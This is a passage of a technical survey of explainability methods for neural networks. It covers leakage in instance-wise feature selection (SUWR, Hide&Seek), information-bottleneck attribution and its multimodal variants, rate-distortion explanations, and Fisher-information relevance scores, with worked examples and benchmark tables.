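2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, use the same values to choose what to reveal next.
4. Repeat, without ever hiding a feature again.

Hidden values cannot influence the choice because the selector never has access to them. In the noise-cancelling example, SUWR can reveal X1 first, stop if it is +2 or −2, and otherwise reveal X2. This selector, listed in the last row of the table above, reveals 1.5 features on average and always predicts Y correctly.

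To keep this guarantee, SUWR has to make its first choice without looking at the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that every leak-free selector has to do the same if an explanation may contain only one feature and all combinations of values are possible. This is because the probability of showing a feature may depend only on that feature's own value, but the probabilities must add up to one regardless of the other values. The noise-cancelling example has the same restriction, even though some combinations never occur, so the best leak-free choice of one feature is always X1. A one-feature explanation then cannot adapt to the individual case, which was the purpose of instance-wise selection.

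To test other methods for leakage, the researchers used ten yes/no features and the target (X1X2 + X3X4 + … + X9X10)². Since they knew the probability of every input, they could calculate the lowest possible error of a leak-free selector for each average number of shown features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a neural network with built-in feature selection) all had errors below this limit, so they all leaked. TabNet predicted the target perfectly from two features. SUWR came close to the limit but did not go below it.

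They also tested the methods on new data from the eleven-feature problems. Where X11 acted as a switch, SUWR always showed it and found at least 97% of the relevant features. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods, by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers suspect that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit. On images of clothing, SUWR with six patches was more accurate than a method that shows the same ten patches for every image. However, large inputs take more computation because the selector has to run again at each stage.

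### Hide&Seek

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training but changes what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. Earlier methods insert a fixed placeholder, usually zero, which can become part of a code.

One example from the literature is a café whose profit depends on hot drinks below 20°C and on iced drinks above it. A selector can show the temperature on cold days and replace it with a placeholder on warm ones. If the predictor learns to treat the placeholder as a sign of warm weather, it predicts as well as it would if the selector always showed the temperature, but the selector shows one feature fewer on warm days. The usual loss, which adds a penalty for each shown feature to the prediction error, is therefore lower.

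Ellinson and colleagues prove this for any feature that matters only through the range in which its value falls. They call the usual loss an ill-posed proxy because the selector that minimises it differs from the one researchers want. Unlike the lemma about encoding a class in one feature, their theorem covers numerical targets and any number of classes. It describes the best solution to the joint training problem, which training may fail to find. It does not apply to REAL-X's separate predictor.

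The theorem also implies that a selector can hide such a feature at least as often as the feature's most common range occurs. In the eleven-feature problems, the most common range of X11 occurs in half of all cases. In practice, INVASE showed X11 in about 51% of cases, and L2X showed it in about 58%.

Hide&Seek replaces the placeholder with a value from a randomly chosen record. To avoid all-or-nothing choices, it blends the two values:

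zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the feature's real value, rᵢ is the random replacement, and the selector chooses mᵢ between 0 and 1. A penalty on the average mᵢ favours hiding features. The penalty starts near zero and grows during training, so that the networks learn to predict before they learn to use fewer features. After training, features with mᵢ above 0.5 count as selected.

In a typical run out of 20, Hide&Seek showed X11 in every case. In the three problems with a switch, it found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, compared with 88% to 98% for REAL-X and 83% to 90% for INVASE. A run took about five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

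Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage is theoretically impossible in an idealised version, where the selector either shows or hides each feature completely and the replacements follow the conditional removal rule. Their argument treats the set of shown features as fixed, but the selector chooses it after seeing the input. Two coin flips give a counterexample. The outcome is whether the coins match, so one coin alone carries no information about it. If the coins differ, the selector keeps the one that landed heads and flips the other again. If they match, it keeps the first and flips the second again. The predictor then receives two tails only if the original coins matched. It gains 0.16 bit of information about the outcome, although only one of the coins it receives shows its original flip.

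The actual method is further from the ideal because it blends values and draws replacements without regard to the other features, so the predictor could learn to recognise unlikely combinations as replacements. The researchers tested for this by making the features strongly correlated, and Hide&Seek still showed the switch, X11, in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence against one form of leakage, but a selector can show the switch and still encode something else.

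The results were less clear on real credit card data with an artificial target. Customers' bills and payments from consecutive months were highly correlated. Age acted as the switch in three of the problems. Hide&Seek had the best balance of correct and incorrect selections in all three, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. In one of the problems without a switch, it found 67% of the relevant features, whereas INVASE found all of them and selected no irrelevant ones.

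Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which contradicts the results of both Puli and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues. They disagree because their tests set different limits on how much REAL-X could select. It selected the switch feature when it could select as many features as it needed, but left out the colour patch when it could select only one. Ellinson and colleagues did not test Hide&Seek under such a limit or compare it with SUWR.

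## Measuring the information a network uses by adding noise

Instance-wise selection shows or hides whole features. A finer measure would give the number of bits a network uses from each part of its input. The most direct calculation uses the mutual information between input and output, but Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that this is infinite because a trained network's output is a deterministic function of its input.

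For example, suppose a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and a network multiplies it by 0.001. Anyone who knows the exact result can recover every decimal place of the feature, and each place carries 3.3 bits, so the mutual information is infinite. It would also be infinite if the network multiplied the feature by 1,000. Mutual information is therefore the same for a feature that the network almost ignores and one that dominates the result. An output with a limited number of classes avoids this problem, but activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to each other, are usually continuous.

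Random noise makes the information finite because it obscures the later decimal places. If a normally distributed signal has variance S and the added noise is also normal, with variance N, the noisy signal carries

½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits about the original. Noise with the same variance as the signal leaves half a bit, and noise with a hundredth of that variance leaves 3.3 bits. The result depends on how much noise the analyst adds, so a method needs a rule for choosing the amount.

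### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed such a rule in 2000, the information bottleneck. It looks for a compressed version Z of the input X that still predicts the target Y, by maximising

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information in Z about the target, and the second imposes a penalty of β for each bit that Z keeps about the input.

In the noise-cancelling example, the two features together contain 2 bits, because four cases are equally likely, but only 1 bit concerns Y. If Z is a copy of both features, the objective is 1 − 2β. If Z is the sum X1 + X2, which equals Y, the objective is 1 − β. A constant Z scores 0. The sum is therefore best when β is between 0 and 1, and a constant Z is best when β is above 1.

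### Information Bottleneck Attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply this idea to networks that have already finished training. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), replaces as much of one layer's activations with noise as it can without spoiling the prediction. The network's own weights do not change. Each activation R becomes

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

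where ε is random noise with the mean and variance that R has across many images, so that the later layers receive values of a familiar size. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. IBA picks a λ for every activation by minimising

log loss for the chosen class + β × information passed

The information passed should be I(R;Z), but nobody can calculate the distribution of Z over all possible images. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution Q, in which the activations are independent and normal with the same means and variances as R. The exact relation is

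I(R;Z) = average D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)) − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z))

The last term cannot be negative, so IBA leaves it out and obtains an upper bound on the information.

The method has two versions. The per-sample bottleneck fits λ to a single image. It starts at λ = 0.993 and takes ten optimisation steps, with ten noisy copies of the image at each step, so it runs the network on 100 samples. It also blurs λ across neighbouring locations, because otherwise the values overfit to a grid pattern. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out the drawback that every explanation needs its own optimisation. The readout bottleneck trains a second network to predict λ from activations at several depths, and can then explain a new image without further optimisation.

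To draw a heatmap, IBA sums the divergences of all activations at each location and enlarges the result to the image's size. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored almost zero.

### What a score in bits measures

Consider an activation with mean 0 and variance 1 across images. If its value for one image is r, its score in bits is

log₂(1/(1 − λ)) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

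This is a special case of a formula that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) derive for a later version of the method in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. The table gives the score for three activation values and three values of λ.

| λ | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
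| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |

With an equal mix of signal and noise, an activation of 1 scores 0.64 bit and an activation of 3 scores about 2.1 bits. The score therefore rises when the activation is more unusual, as well as when IBA keeps more of it. A bright spot on a heatmap can mark a location where the network needs a precise copy of an ordinary value, or one where an extreme value is mixed equally with noise. As λ approaches 1, the score grows without limit, and the original problem of infinite information returns.

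The same example shows that the bound can be loose. If the activation is normally distributed and λ is always one half, the average score is 0.64 bit, but the true mutual information is 0.5 bit by the formula for noisy signals. The difference of 0.14 bit is the term that IBA leaves out. Correlations between activations widen the gap because the bound counts their shared information several times.

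The bits also measure information about the layer's activations rather than about the class, so a region with 3 bits per pixel does not supply 3 bits about whether the picture shows a monkey. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the layer that Schulz and colleagues analysed has about 400,000 activations. With their preferred β, the scores averaged about 0.1 bits per activation, or tens of thousands of bits per image, although 10 bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 classes.

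### The comparison with ten other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s. In the degradation test, they replaced square tiles of an image with a constant value, once starting with the highest-scoring tiles and once with the lowest. The score is the area between the two curves of the network's confidence, so higher is better. In the box test, they counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. The table shows results for 14-by-14 tiles. Integrated gradients and the two forms of Grad-CAM use the gradients of the model's output.

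| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, per-sample | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

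IBA's lead in the degradation test is slim, and Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on that test, while the baselines ran with the settings their inventors recommended. Its lead in the box test is large, but that test measures whether a heatmap falls on the object, and a network might recognise a locomotive by the tracks under it. In a third test, the researchers randomised the network's weights, and IBA's heatmaps changed, as explanations of the network should. The heatmaps of two baselines, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even after much of the network had been randomised.

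Later work has applied the method to other kinds of models. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) tested both versions on a video classifier and found the readout heatmaps less clear and less consistent than the per-sample ones, which agrees with the original recommendation.

### What zero bits guarantees

If a region scores zero, noise has replaced everything the layer holds at that location, and the network can still predict the class. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the prediction does not need the region. Because IBA adds noise everywhere at once, the network can predict the class without all the zero-scoring regions together. Feature ablation cannot show this because it removes only one feature at a time.

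They extend the guarantee to scores close to zero, but this is less secure because small scores can add up over hundreds of thousands of activations.

Schulz and colleagues also concede that the network may still use a zero-scoring region without added noise. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the network combines the evidence from both. IBA can replace one dog with noise and keep the prediction, so that dog scores zero even though it contributed to the original output. Which dog scores zero may depend on the random noise during optimisation.

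The network with noise can also behave very differently from the original. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly, but 98.4% with a per-sample bottleneck at the preferred β. The optimisation aims at the correct label, so it removes evidence against that label. For most of the images that the network had misclassified, IBA found noise that produced the correct label. A heatmap for such an image shows which evidence could support the correct label, but does little to explain why the network chose a different one. Because IBA fits λ using the label, the choice of λ could also convey the label by itself, as the choice of features can in L2X.

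One way to remove the gap between the noisy and the original network is to include the noise during training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) places bottlenecks on the communication between image patches while training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network is then analyzed under the same conditions in which it was trained. But this approach requires training a new model, so it cannot explain one already in use.

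### From layers to pixels and words

IBA measures information at a layer inside the network, so producing a heatmap requires mapping the scores back to the pixels. In an image classifier, neighbouring locations in a layer depend on overlapping patches of the image, so enlarging the layer's map to the size of the image is only an approximation. A layer closer to the input would give a sharper map, but Zhang and colleagues found that the upper bound gets worse there, because the assumption of independent, normal activations fits early layers poorly. In a picture of a broom beside a bin, the broom faded from the heatmap as they moved the bottleneck towards the input.

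Their solution, InputIBA, works in three steps:

1. Run IBA on a deep layer, where its assumptions are more reasonable.
2. Search for a pattern of noise on the pixels that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer.
3. Use this pattern as the starting assumption for a second bottleneck, directly on the pixels.

The second bottleneck penalizes only information beyond what the pattern from step 2 already lets through. The method does not need a layer that preserves the layout of the image, so it also works on text. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and found that it highlighted relevant words in a film review where ordinary IBA did not.

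Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to BERT, a twelve-layer language model. They removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens (words or parts of words) and measured the drop in the probability of the target class. On film reviews the drop was 0.229 for IBA, 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for LIME. IBA also produced the largest drop on the three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On news articles its drop was the smallest, at 0.029, compared with 0.036 and 0.033 for integrated gradients and LIME respectively.

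The results depended on which layer contained the bottleneck. Layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores, and the main comparison used layer 9. By that depth, the activations at each position contain information from other words, so a high score for a position does not necessarily mean that the word there was important.

### Images with captions

CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, turns images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar if the text describes the image. It can therefore compare the two without a class label. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replace the label with the other half of the pair. Their method, M2IB, finds the noise for an image by maximising

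I(Z_image; caption) − β I(Z_image; image)

and does the same for the caption with the roles reversed. In practice, the first term becomes the similarity between the noisy image's numbers and the caption's. Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on web images and on chest X-rays with written findings, and report more accurate heatmaps than gradient, perturbation and attention methods gave.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, raise four objections to IBA and M2IB. First, random noise makes the heatmap vary between runs. Second, the choice of β can change the explanation completely. Third, the scores are never negative, so they cannot mark evidence against a prediction. For example, M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the caption was about a dog. Fourth, the scores come from the information that passes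 through the layer and are only indirectly linked to the prediction.

Their alternative, NIB, multiplies all activations by a single number λ and removes the randomness by letting the variance of the noise, σ², shrink to zero. They report an average improvement over earlier methods of 9% for images and 59% for text. However, they prove only that an upper bound on the information rises with λ. This bound is proportional to λ²/σ², so as σ² approaches zero, the bound becomes infinite for every λ above zero. Without noise, halving the activations removes no information, so NIB no longer provides the measurement in bits that motivated IBA.

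In a newer comparison of the two methods, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026, *TIB*) measured how much each heatmap overlapped with the object that the caption described, as a share of the area that either covered. M2IB reached 14.2%, NIB 12.0% and Grad-CAM 8.9%. On other measures, such as how much the match between image and caption weakened when only the highlighted parts remained, NIB was sometimes better than M2IB and sometimes worse.

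Huang and colleagues also object that M2IB and NIB produce a confident heatmap even when the caption does not fit the image. The objective rewards any statistical connection between the two, including accidental ones in mismatched pairs. IBA similarly found support for labels that the network had rejected. Huang and colleagues' method, TIB, estimates how reliable each pair is and weakens the requirement to match the caption when reliability is low. It reached an overlap of 16.3% on matching captions and 11.8% on captions they had altered, compared with 8.7% for M2IB. TIB's designers ran this comparison themselves, and even the best overlap was low.

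### The smallest part that preserves the output

Rate-distortion explanation avoids measuring bits inside the network. In information theory, rate-distortion theory studies how far someone can compress a signal if they accept a limited error. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat an explanation as a compressed input. They keep a set S of features, fill in the others at random, and measure how much the model output Φ changes:

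D(S) = average of ½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²

Here x is the original input and y is the partly random one. The explanation is the smallest S for which D(S) stays below a chosen limit. The "rate" is the number of features in S. *Zorro* (2021) adapts the idea to networks that process graphs. It also gives the standard form of the theory, in which the rate is the mutual information between the input and its compressed version.

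The rule for choosing the random values can determine which features count as relevant. In the noise-cancelling example with X1 = 0 and X2 = +1, a model outputs 1 if X1 + X2 is positive and 0 otherwise. The limit on D(S) is 0.125, which lets the output change in up to a quarter of cases. Under the marginal removal rule, keeping X2 alone preserves the output three times out of four, so {X2} is the explanation. Under the conditional rule, keeping either feature alone preserves the output only half the time, so the explanation needs both.

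Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Macdonald and colleagues study yes/no features and ask whether a set of at most k features preserves the output with a given probability. Even checking one set means counting how many ways of filling in the other features leave the output unchanged, and the number of possible ways doubles with each feature left to fill in. They show that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which contains the problems a computer could solve by guessing a solution if it could get the answer to any such counting question in one step. Researchers believe NP^PP-complete problems are much harder than those in NP.

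Allowing a somewhat larger set does not make the problem tractable. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. The proof builds a classifier from a logical formula. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, a small set of features preserves the classifier's output, and if none does, only a much larger set will. An efficient algorithm with a good enough guarantee could therefore efficiently decide whether any given formula can be true, which is impossible unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to explain.

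Macdonald and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They give each feature a score s between 0 and 1, mix it with noise n as y = sx + (1 − s)n, and minimise D(s) plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. The mixing is the same as in IBA but is applied to the input, and the penalty measures how much of each feature remains rather than how many bits of information remain. To avoid drawing many random samples, they pass the mean and variance of the noisy input through the network layer by layer, treating the activations at each layer as normally distributed.

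They tested the method by starting with a random image and restoring the original pixels in order of relevance. On handwritten digits, the output approached its original value faster than with any other method tested, including SHAP and LIME. On colour photographs, the method was fastest for the first pixels, but others did better once many pixels had been restored. The test gives the method an advantage because it estimates almost the same quantity that the method minimises.

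Later versions let the analyst choose what to keep and how to disturb the rest. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) applies the scores to components of another representation of the image instead of its pixels. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) aims for a simplified signal that people can interpret.

Macdonald and colleagues compared two kinds of noise, both normally distributed and estimated from the training images. In one, every pixel was independent, while the other reproduced the main correlations between pixels. The resulting maps were similar for a handwritten six, highlighting an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. They differed more for a photograph of a dog, where the map made with correlated noise showed details of the face that were missing from the other.

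## Fisher information as a measure of relevance

The noise methods above disturb an input by a chosen amount. Fisher information considers an arbitrarily small change instead, and measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to it. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it in the 1920s to describe how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If the distribution of an observation z depends on a quantity θ, the Fisher information about θ is

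I(θ) = average of (d log p(z|θ)/dθ)²

with natural logarithms. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, this is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) per flip, or 4 for a fair coin. A hundred flips carry 400. Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, state the classical consequence, the Cramér-Rao bound: no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/I(θ). After 100 flips of a fair coin, the standard error is therefore at least 0.05.

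### Three quantities with one name

A neural network's output probabilities depend on its weights and input, so researchers can study how a small change in either affects those probabilities. Another version of this analysis uses a single function instead of the output distribution.

| Version | What changes slightly | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The network's weights | The probabilities of all classes, for one input |
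| Input | The features | The probabilities of all classes, for one input |
| Functional | The features, averaged over noisy copies of the input | Any non-negative function, such as the probability of one class |

The input version is the most direct measure of a feature's relevance. It is a matrix with one row and one column per feature:

G = Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

Here ∇ is the list of derivatives with respect to the features. Each diagonal entry of the matrix gives the sensitivity to one feature, and the other entries show how changes in two features reinforce or cancel each other.

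G approximates a Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the input changes by a small amount d, then

D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|x+d)) ≈ ½ dᵀGd nats

This follows from expanding log p(y|x+d) in powers of d and averaging over the original probabilities. The first-order terms cancel because the probabilities must still sum to one. The second-order terms average to −½ dᵀGd, and the divergence is the negative of that. Halving a small change therefore quarters the divergence. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that a score based on the slope of the divergence would be zero for every feature, since the divergence is at its minimum when the input is unchanged.

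### A confident logistic model

A logistic model adds up its features with weights w and converts the sum, which is the log-odds, into a probability p. Its Fisher matrix is

G = p(1 − p) wwᵀ

A feature with a weight of 1 scores 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. If a bank's model uses only one feature, that feature decides every application, but its score is about 25 times lower for an applicant with a 99% chance of repaying than for one with a 50% chance. The measure therefore makes the feature appear almost irrelevant to the model's confident decisions.

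The approximation also fails for larger changes. Lowering the feature by 4.6 units would reduce the confident applicant's probability to 50%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.15 bit, but the true value is 0.92 bit.

In the noise-cancelling example, a logistic model with the same weight a on both features approaches the perfect solution as a grows. X1 + X2 is always +1 or −1, so both features score p(1 − p)a² for every input, although X1 alone carries half a bit about the target and X2 alone carries none. The off-diagonal entries of G have the same value, which means that raising X1 and lowering X2 by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. This relationship cannot be seen from separate scores for the two features.

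Both scores also shrink as the model improves. They are 0.42 at a = 2, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 88%, and 0.005 at a = 10, when that probability is almost 100%.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) shows that, with more than two classes, G is the covariance of the gradients of the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities. At this level of approximation, a classifier of ten digits therefore responds to at most nine independent directions of change among its 784 pixels. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies this to adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to fool a network. Such an alteration can affect the output only through those directions.

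### Scores for the words in a prompt

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which, unlike words, can change by small amounts. Liu and colleagues show that the sum of the diagonal entries of G for one token is proportional to the average divergence after a tiny random change to that token's numbers. Their Fisher Scope saves computation by keeping only the direction in the model's final layer to which the output distribution is most sensitive.

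They tested Fisher Scope on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. They blanked out the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of tokens and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. Fisher Scope produced a larger average fall than two older gradient methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In those cases its average falls ranged from 0.80 to 1.81, and its lead was small, between 0.02 and 0.11. In the remaining case, integrated gradients produced a fall of 1.34, compared with 1.20 for Fisher Scope.

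Fisher Scope never uses the correct token, but the test measures only that token's probability. The tokens that shift the whole distribution therefore seem to be largely the ones that matter for the right answer. This makes the method suitable for translation, where several continuations may be equally good.

### Fisher information sensitivity

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use the parameter version to detect adversarial attacks. If a slight adjustment of the weights would greatly change the output for an image, the image fits poorly with what the network has learned. Even a small network has about a million weights, so its full matrix would have 10¹² entries. They therefore consider only one direction v in the space of weights, the direction of a training step towards the predicted class. The Fisher information in that direction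 is

Σ A_c B_c

where the sum runs over the classes, A_c is the derivative of the probability of class c in direction v, and B_c is the derivative of its logarithm.

To find out which pixels contribute, Martin and Elster imagine adding a little noise to one pixel at a time. Their Fisher information sensitivity is

FISᵢ = Σ (∂A_c/∂xᵢ)(∂B_c/∂xᵢ)

A complete expansion would also include second derivatives of A_c and B_c with respect to the pixel, so FIS measures only part of the noise's effect. FIS measures how a pixel affects the fit between the image and the trained weights, which may differ from the pixel's effect on the prediction.

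The sum of the diagonal entries of the parameter matrix separated altered images from originals with a score of 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.86 on pictures of fruit and 0.79 on CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FIS maps covered most of the digit in original images but only part of it in altered ones. When an altered aeroplane was classified as a bird, the map mostly marked one end of the aeroplane. The maps did not simply trace the altered pixels. The evidence about the maps comes from a handful of pictures, with no measure of their accuracy.

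The follow-up *Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (Martin and Elster, 2020) used a similar measure to detect photographs with an inverted green channel, with a score of 0.76. An ensemble of five networks did equally well, and the entropy of one network's output scored 0.63. But when the researchers added heavy noise to a picture of a street, the network's output became almost certain and the Fisher measure fell towards zero. As in the logistic model, near-certainty hid the dependence on the input, here for an image that should have been flagged as unusual.

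### Functional entropy and its bound

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, consider many noisy copies of an input rather than a single small change. Let f be the probability that the network gives to one class. Its functional entropy over the noisy copies is

Ent(f) = E[f log f] − E[f] log E[f]

Functional entropy measures how much the prediction changes between copies, and is zero only if f has the same value for every copy. If f is 0.9 for half of the copies and 0.1 for the other half, the functional entropy is 0.27 bit. If f is always 0.5, the functional entropy is zero, even though the ordinary entropy of a two-class output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, would be 1 bit.

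Summed over all classes, however, functional entropy equals the mutual information between the noisy input and the model output. In the example, the other class adds 0.27 bit, and the total of 0.53 bit is the information that one noisy copy carries about the output.

Functional entropy is hard to estimate from samples because it contains the logarithm of an average. Gat and colleagues therefore use the log-Sobolev inequality, which bounds it for independent normal noise of variance 1:

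Ent(f) ≤ ½ E[‖∇f‖²/f]

The expectation on the right is the functional Fisher information. The two sides are equal for some functions, including f(x) = eˣ. When we sum over the classes, the right side becomes half the average trace of G. The network's total sensitivity around an input therefore limits how much information a noisy version of that input can carry about the output.

Real features are correlated, so Gat and colleagues extend the inequality to noise with any covariance matrix Σ, by rescaling the input until the noise is independent:

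Ent(f) ≤ ½ E[∇fᵀ Σ ∇f / f]

### From a bound on the total to a score per feature

With independent noise, the functional Fisher information is a sum with one term for each feature, E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²/f]. Gat and colleagues treat each term as that feature's contribution. A property called tensorization, used in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (Gat, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), gives this some justification. If the inputs are independent, the total functional entropy is at most the sum of the average functional entropies from varying one input at a time, and half of each Fisher information term is an upper bound on the corresponding average entropy. Gat, Schwartz and colleagues used such bounds in training to make networks draw on several kinds of input, and reached 68.5% accuracy on the question-answering dataset SocialIQ, compared with a previous best of 64.8%.

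But an upper bound can be far too high, and by a different factor for each feature. Suppose

f = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000 x₁) + 0.1 tanh(x₂)

The first feature moves the probability by at most one percentage point from its midpoint, whereas the second can move it by almost ten. Yet the first scores thousands of times higher because the function oscillates steeply. The inequality for the total still holds, but it does not determine how to divide the total.

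For correlated features, Gat and colleagues score feature i by

E[(Σⱼ Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ]

This formula omits the division by f that appears in the full definition, so the scores do not add up to the functional Fisher information. For a class with a probability near 1%, dividing by f would make the scores about 100 times larger. Without the division, their sum bounds the variance of f, by the Poincaré inequality, which Gat, Schwartz and colleagues also use. If f barely varies among the noisy copies, the division makes little difference to the ranking. The 2022 paper describes its method as a normalised form of an older one, which suggests that the division may be missing only from the printed formula.

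Individual scores can also be negative, which an amount of information cannot be. If two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and f has slopes of 2 and −1, the scores are 2.2 and −0.8. Their total of 1.4 is still a valid bound.

The choice of covariance matters even more in the noise-cancelling example. The table gives the scores, not divided by f, for a model whose slope is 1 in both features.

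| Noise | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of all four cases | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance within one class | 0 | 0 |
| One feature at a time, given the other | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, X2 scores zero because it is uncorrelated with X1 + X2, the quantity the model uses. In the third row, X1 + X2 is constant within each class, so noise that follows the class covariance never changes the prediction. Gat and colleagues use the class covariance in their experiments and recommend adding a small amount to its diagonal when it is degenerate. Doing so here would give both features the same tiny score.

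The last row follows a corollary in the same paper that holds some features fixed and draws the others from their conditional distribution. The scores are never negative, and each feature's score comes from a valid bound on the effect of varying that feature alone. They rank X1 above X2, as conditional mutual information does.

### How the covariance-weighted scores performed

Gat and colleagues compared their scores with three methods that average gradients over noisy inputs: SmoothGrad, SmoothGradSQ (which squares the gradients) and VarGrad (which takes their variance). They masked from 10% to 90% of the input, starting with the lowest-scoring features, and measured how often the network kept its original prediction. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

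| Method | Spoken commands | CIFAR10 images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 47.2 | 53.8 | 73.9 |
| SmoothGradSQ | 39.4 | 58.4 | 76.3 |
| VarGrad | 49.2 | 65.0 | 71.9 |
| Covariance-weighted scores | 76.3 | 65.1 | 79.4 |

The advantage was large for speech and negligible over VarGrad for images. The networks were also fairly weak, with accuracies between 68% and 78%.

Nearly all of the difference between the new scores and SmoothGradSQ came from the covariance. On images, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with SmoothGradSQ when the covariance was left out, and 0.13 when it was included. The experiments therefore support taking correlations between features into account more than they support functional entropy as a definition of relevance.

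The method failed on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It gave every word almost the same score, with differences only in the fifth significant digit, and so did SmoothGrad. Gat and colleagues suspect that attention ties the words too closely together. Liu and colleagues' later results on six transformers suggest that other Fisher scores can still distinguish between the words.

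### Information about a physical quantity

*Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks* (Weimar, Rachbauer et al., 2025) returns to Fisher's original question of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. The researchers photographed a small figure on a slide in very dim light and trained a network to estimate its horizontal position. Here θ is the true position, and the Fisher information in the images limits how precise any unbiased estimate of θ can be.

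Each layer can lose this information but never add to it, so comparing the layers shows where the network discards it. Since nobody can calculate the distribution of thousands of noisy activations, Weimar and colleagues use a lower bound called linear Fisher information:

J(θ) = (dμ/dθ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (dμ/dθ)

Here μ is the mean of a layer's activations and Σ is their covariance. J is high when a small movement of the figure shifts the average activations by more than the noise does. J doesn't capture information that appears only in the spread of the activations. To recover this information, the researchers pass the activations through random nonlinear functions, increasing the number of outputs until J stops rising.

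Before training, the network lost much of the information at layers that reduced the number of activations or were otherwise impossible to invert. After training, about 80% of the information reached the output. On simulated data with normal noise, almost all of it did. The loss on real images seems to come from the wide range of positions the network had to cover, since the loss disappeared when the researchers trained a network on only three neighbouring positions.

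The same calculation shows when to stop training. Once the average squared error on the training data falls below 1/I(θ), the network must be fitting noise. In both experiments, this point was close to the minimum of the error on new data, although the calculation used no new data. The rule works only if the network can come close to the theoretical limit.

This work measures information in whole layers, so it does not rank input features. But it avoids the problem of infinite mutual information between a network's input and output, because Fisher information about θ stays finite as long as the images are noisy.

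### Comparison with mutual information

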